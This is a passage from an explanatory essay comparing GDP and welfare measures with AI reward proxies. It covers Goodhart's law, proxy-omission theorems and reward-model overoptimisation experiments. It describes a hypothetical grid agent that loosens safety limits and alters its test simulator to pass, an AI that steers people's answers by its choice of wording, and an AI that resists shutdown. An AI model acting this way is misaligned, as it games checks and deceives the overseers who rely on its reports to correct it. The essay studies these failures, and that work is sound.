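The gap remained when he allowed for differences in industry and income, and it was larger where governments had more to gain from exaggerating or faced fewer checks. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he adds that the excess shows up in public investment and government consumption, but not in foreign trade, which outsiders can verify. The lights are also an imperfect proxy. According to Gibson (2021), *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer*, the older satellite images were blurred and uncalibrated, and couldn't register differences among the brightest places. These faults would distort the comparison only if they affected autocracies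 differently, perhaps because more of their growth took place in city centres that were already too bright for the satellites to register it, but that would not explain why the excess doesn't show up in the trade figures.

An optimiser rewarded for raising a chained index could exploit the formula without falsifying any figures. It could repeatedly take an economy through a cycle that adds 22 percent to the index and returns every quantity to its starting level. Even if it destroyed a tenth of both goods after each cycle, the index would still rise by about 10 percent per cycle.

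The planner who closed every bakery to make more phones also reported accurate figures and used a formula without loops, but moved the economy to a state where the formula's prices didn't apply. Auditors can catch false figures and statisticians can repair a formula, but neither would have prevented the closures.

One optimiser can use several of these methods at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on how few outages occur and on whether its code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Altering the simulator falsifies a reading, while loosening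 the limits moves the grid to a state where a low number of outages no longer means that the grid is safe.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The idea is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell, who arguably made the point first, warned that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

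Neither version explains why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest readings partly reflect lucky errors | The country with the fastest reported growth probably grew less than it reported |
| Extremal | A relationship that held in the ordinary range fails outside it | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for |
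| Causal | Acting on the measure, or on something linked to it, breaks the link | A teacher trains pupils in test technique, and scores become a poorer guide to what else they can do |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | In a story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable, because no proxy is exact, but it needn't do any harm. Suppose countries' true growth and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. Then on average 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, of a country's lead in measured growth is real. Anyone who picks the country with the highest measured growth should expect its true lead to be smaller than its measured lead, but higher measured growth still means higher true growth on average.

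Under the other variants, a higher reading can be a bad sign. Falsifying GDP is adversarial Goodhart when a government does it to deceive its lenders, and causal Goodhart when a planner does it to figures meant for his own use. The chained-index loop is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart that changes only the reading. Closing the bakeries is extremal Goodhart, the variant that matters most when the world changes radically.

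### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which even careful maximisation leads to such extremes. The model's world has several features that people value and limited resources to provide them. More of any feature is better but takes more resources, and each has a minimum level. The proxy counts only some of the features.

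They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the optimiser would not have finished.

The paper's example is an online service that recommends posts and videos. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Since well-being is very hard to measure, the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose each feature has a floor of zero, revenue and engagement start at 2, and variety and well-being start at 6, for a total of 16. The optimiser might pass through the best possible state, with each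 feature at 5 and a total of 20, but it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving omitted features to their floors isn't always a loss. To show when it is, they add a condition called compactness. Ignoring the floors, the set of states that meet the resource limit and reach a given level of value must be closed and bounded, for every such level. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is bad. Under this condition, for any level of value, however low, maximising the proxy ends below that level if the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

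The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. He uses an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y. Resources limit the two to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Here is one route an optimiser might take from a world with 3 of each:

| x | y | 2^x + 2^y | True value |
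|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

At first the optimiser uses spare resources, and value rises nearly to its maximum of 6.64, which requires 3.32 units each of happiness (x) and beauty (y). After that, each extra bit of happiness requires giving up more beauty. Gaining the last 0.08 units of happiness means losing a whole unit of beauty, and value ends well below where it began.

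If people start with 2 of each instead, value begins at 4. The optimiser ends in the same place, with a value of 4.25, so people are slightly better off. Compactness holds from both starting points, so it can't explain why only one leads to harm. The outcome depends on the floor on beauty. If beauty could fall to −1, the optimiser would finish at a value of about 3.29, which is worse than either start.

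Compactness is also too demanding, because it requires that there be no limit to how bad things can get. If there were a limit, every feasible state, however extreme, would be at least that good. Neth replaces x + y with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. The states stay in the same order and the optimiser ends up in the same place, but compactness no longer holds.

He proposes two other conditions:

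- Minimal Balance: in every achievable state with the highest true value, some omitted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy misses the best achievable state. Minimal Balance holds in the example, where the shortfall is about 2.4. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. Actual Balance holds when the world starts with 3 of each feature, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails when the world starts with 2 of each. Both conditions depend only on how states rank, or even just on which are best, so neither requires a numerical measure of how good a state is.

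Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since it stipulates that a world without the omitted feature would be worse than today's, but it is still useful for identifying what to check. GDP leaves out things such as free time, clean air and long life. Few people in a rich country would completely give up any one of these for any amount of output, so Actual Balance is plausible for GDP there.

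The assumption about costs is more doubtful. In the model, cutting a feature that the measure omits always frees resources, but a country produces less when its workers fall ill. Someone maximising GDP has therefore had good reason to keep people healthy and educated, which helps to explain why GDP has tracked welfare as well as it has. If machines did nearly all the work, that reason would mostly disappear, and the economy would look much more like the model. The model also describes only where maximisation ends, and true value may rise for a long time first.

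A proxy can also fail by counting something it should leave out. People want wealth mostly for what they can do with it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that can either stay with a useful means or use it to reach the real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time elsewhere before it can try again. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 for every step the agent spends with the means. Staying with the means then yields more reward per step than occasionally reaching the goal, so the agent never reaches it. An optimiser that valued a nation's wealth slightly for its own sake might likewise keep building factories and never let anyone consume what they could make.

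### When the gap does no harm

A proxy can also turn out better than expected. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, shows this with simple algebra. Let U be the proxy and V a true goal that keeps pace with U at first and then falls behind. Define another goal, V′ = 2U − V. When U is 10 and V is 6, V′ is 14. When U reaches 20 and V has dropped to 2, V′ is 38. In the ordinary range all three are about equal, so data from there fit V′ as well as V.

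V′ is artificial, but there are natural cases. If someone cares about total income and uses its logarithm as a proxy, each equal increase in the logarithm raises income by more than the last. In an example from Neth, true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5. Spending everything on y maximises both the proxy and true value.

A gap between proxy and goal therefore doesn't imply harm. The case for expecting harm is that people value many things, that extra amounts of one make up less and less for the loss of another, and that resources can usually move between them. A more general reason for caution is that a correlation needs some cause to sustain it, and that cause may stop operating when an optimiser moves outside ordinary conditions. The true goal is then more likely to fall back to a mediocre level than to reach a very high one.

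This also helps to explain why two centuries of economic growth have coincided with better lives. A poor country that pursues GDP above all else may resemble the world with 2 of each feature, which has so many unused possibilities that even a lopsided improvement leaves people better off. A rich country has more to lose, so it is closer to the world with 3 of each. Voters, laws and habits have also limited countries' pursuit of GDP long before they reached the bottom row of the table.

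### When the parts of happiness come apart

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that someone can list the features that matter, even if the proxy omits some. Armstrong describes a difficulty with the features themselves. A word such as "happiness" refers to several things that usually occur together: a feeling of contentment, smiling, certain chemicals in the brain, and saying "I am happy" in surveys. It also covers things people take for granted, such as that whoever is happy is a living being and remains the same person from day to day.

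The things we associate with happiness can occur without each other. Someone with a paralysed face can be happy without smiling, and a computer program can print "I am happy" forever without feeling anything. People can decide how to extend the word to cases like these. This choice matters little if they only want to describe the world, but it matters more if happiness is a target. If a definition excludes people with amnesia who can't form new memories, an optimiser can sacrifice their contentment for anything the definition does count.

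Armstrong imagines an AI system that gets a reward whenever someone clicks "I'm happy with that interaction". In its training data, people who click that button nearly always smile as well, so the data don't show whether the system should maximise clicks or smiles. Later, a smiling customer leaves before the survey appears, and a bored one clicks at random. Maximising clicks now requires different actions from maximising smiles, a problem Armstrong calls reward splintering.

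Happiness scores can change when happiness doesn't, even if nobody tries to raise them, because people's idea of a seven can shift. An optimiser could cause such a shift on purpose. For example, a government could raise the average score by hiding from its citizens how well people live elsewhere, and their answers would still be sincere. If lower hopes also made people more content, even a perfect measure of satisfaction would rise. Amartya Sen warned about this kind of contentment.

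### Experiments with over-optimised reward models

AI developers have watched proxies fail under controlled conditions. They want chatbots to give answers that people find helpful, but they can't ask a person to judge every answer. Instead, people compare some pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. These scores are the proxy for how helpful people find the answers.

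Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then maximised a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

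The simplest way to do this is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The amount of optimisation is the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from that of the original chatbot. In this case it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

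gold score = d(α − βd)

where α is how steeply the score climbs at first and β is how strongly it turns down. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at roughly the best of 1,400 answers and then fall, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to better gold scores.

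They attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. OpenAI found at the time that in tasks such as summarising text, the true objective began to fall at a divergence of around 10.

Developers have since adopted methods that train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the standard of quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as persistent whether developers use these methods, train with a reward model, or choose among finished answers.

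The most precise recent results concern the value of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. In theory and in the experiments, the largest improvement one can achieve grows roughly in proportion to

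√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold scores. A straight line in M explained only 57 percent. Plain ln M did almost as well as its square root, at 99.0 percent, though results for the larger proxies favour the square root.

Either way, learning more about ordinary answers does little to make extreme ones safe. Taken literally, the formula implies that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 40 percent and justifies only about 6 more units of divergence. If welfare measures behave similarly, which nobody has tested, another century of GDP figures from ordinary economies would add little to what an optimiser could safely do with them.

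Both experiments used another model as the standard of quality. A proxy could match that model perfectly and still miss what people value, and the experiments would not detect this failure. Gao and colleagues add that their systems were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the pattern might not hold for more capable ones.

In a theoretical model by Marklund and colleagues, a capable agent that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the goal contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. An incompetent agent is safe; a robot that moves at random, for example, just falls over. A capable agent can reach a vast number of unusual states, and its designers can't know in advance which ones. The goal must therefore rank enough safe states that the agent can reach at least one of them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that fully describing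 a single outcome might take terabytes of data, and that the goal might need to include millions or billions of outcomes.

That conclusion depends heavily on how far judgements carry over from one outcome to another. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows similar outcomes to share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that designers would still need far too much information. But neither version captures the general principles people learn. Someone who has learned that a blackout is bad, for example, doesn't need a separate lesson for every possible blackout. The theorem explains why designers can't patch every failure in advance better than it estimates how much information they would need.

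### Replacing the measure as conditions change

A proxy that is accurate only near the current state can be used for small changes and then replaced. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this succeeds. They define a feature's sensitivity as the true value added by spending a small amount of resources on it. In Neth's example, a world with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty gains four times as much value from resources spent on beauty as from resources spent on happiness. Someone who switched the proxy to beauty at that point, and switched back whenever happiness became the better use, would stay close to the best state.

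They prove that updating the proxy in this way improves the outcome as long as the optimiser doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to respond. If the optimiser also keeps every other feature constant while it trades the most sensitive feature against the least sensitive, the process reaches the best state. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true value, and that anyone who could do so would have little need for a proxy.

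Repeatedly replacing a proxy resembles chaining a price index. The source of the new proxies determines whether the process is also path dependent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive each proxy from one fixed standard of value, so every step raises that value and the process can't go in a circle. If each new proxy instead reflects current prices or current wants, as the weights in chained GDP do, every step can look like an improvement even when the steps together lead back to the starting point or somewhere worse.

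### Using several measures, or pushing less hard

Tracking several measures at once leaves out fewer features. In the recommendation example, the final value is 10 if the proxy counts one feature, 14.1 if it counts two, 17.3 if it counts three and 20 if it counts all four. But every omitted feature still falls to zero. This is tolerable when the features' values add up, but disastrous if people can't live without one of the omitted features. A set of measures also needs a rule for weighing a gain in one against a loss in another, which is the problem a single index was meant to solve.

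Neth discusses stopping as soon as things get worse. Starting from 2 of each feature, an optimiser that first used up its spare resources on happiness would reach 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, with a value of 6. Stopping there would be much better than continuing until happiness was maximised. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Marklund and colleagues similarly prove that, with the right proxy and weak enough optimisation, even a little information about what people want gives their agents a better result than acting blindly.

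It is hard to know when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold score, but no government has one for welfare. Damage may take years to appear, and a war or a drought can lower welfare while a policy is helping. An AI system might also resist being switched off. Stopping early also gives up benefits, since an agent too weak to cause a catastrophe may be unable to cure a disease.

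A more conservative optimiser could try to leave alone everything the proxy omits. With the omitted features held constant, the designers can choose a proxy that rises only when true value does. But it's hard to avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed. When several definitions fit the evidence, Armstrong suggests giving most weight to whichever one is doing worst. In Neth's example, an optimiser that didn't know whether happiness or beauty was the goal could maximise the smaller of the two. It would end with 3.32 of each, the best state of all. This method can protect a feature only if at least one candidate goal includes it, as is true of both features here.

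### Asking people

The remaining remedy is to keep asking people what they want. For chatbots, this means collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions that they did not test, that dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, whether from one to two or from ten to twenty. Retraining counteracts the downturn, but it doesn't remove the regressional error, which is part of α.

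Armstrong proposes that an AI system should ask about the cases where plausible definitions disagree most. The system that gets its reward from clicks would ask about the smiling customer who left early. He says this breaks down if the system is capable enough to predict how people would answer each version of a question. If one wording would lead them to endorse clicks and another to endorse smiles, the system would choose its own goal by choosing the wording. People could give it examples of manipulative questions to avoid, but it could influence those examples in the same way.

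Even an honest questioner would have to decide whether to ask people before a radical change, when nobody has lived the new life, or afterwards, when the change may already have altered what they want.
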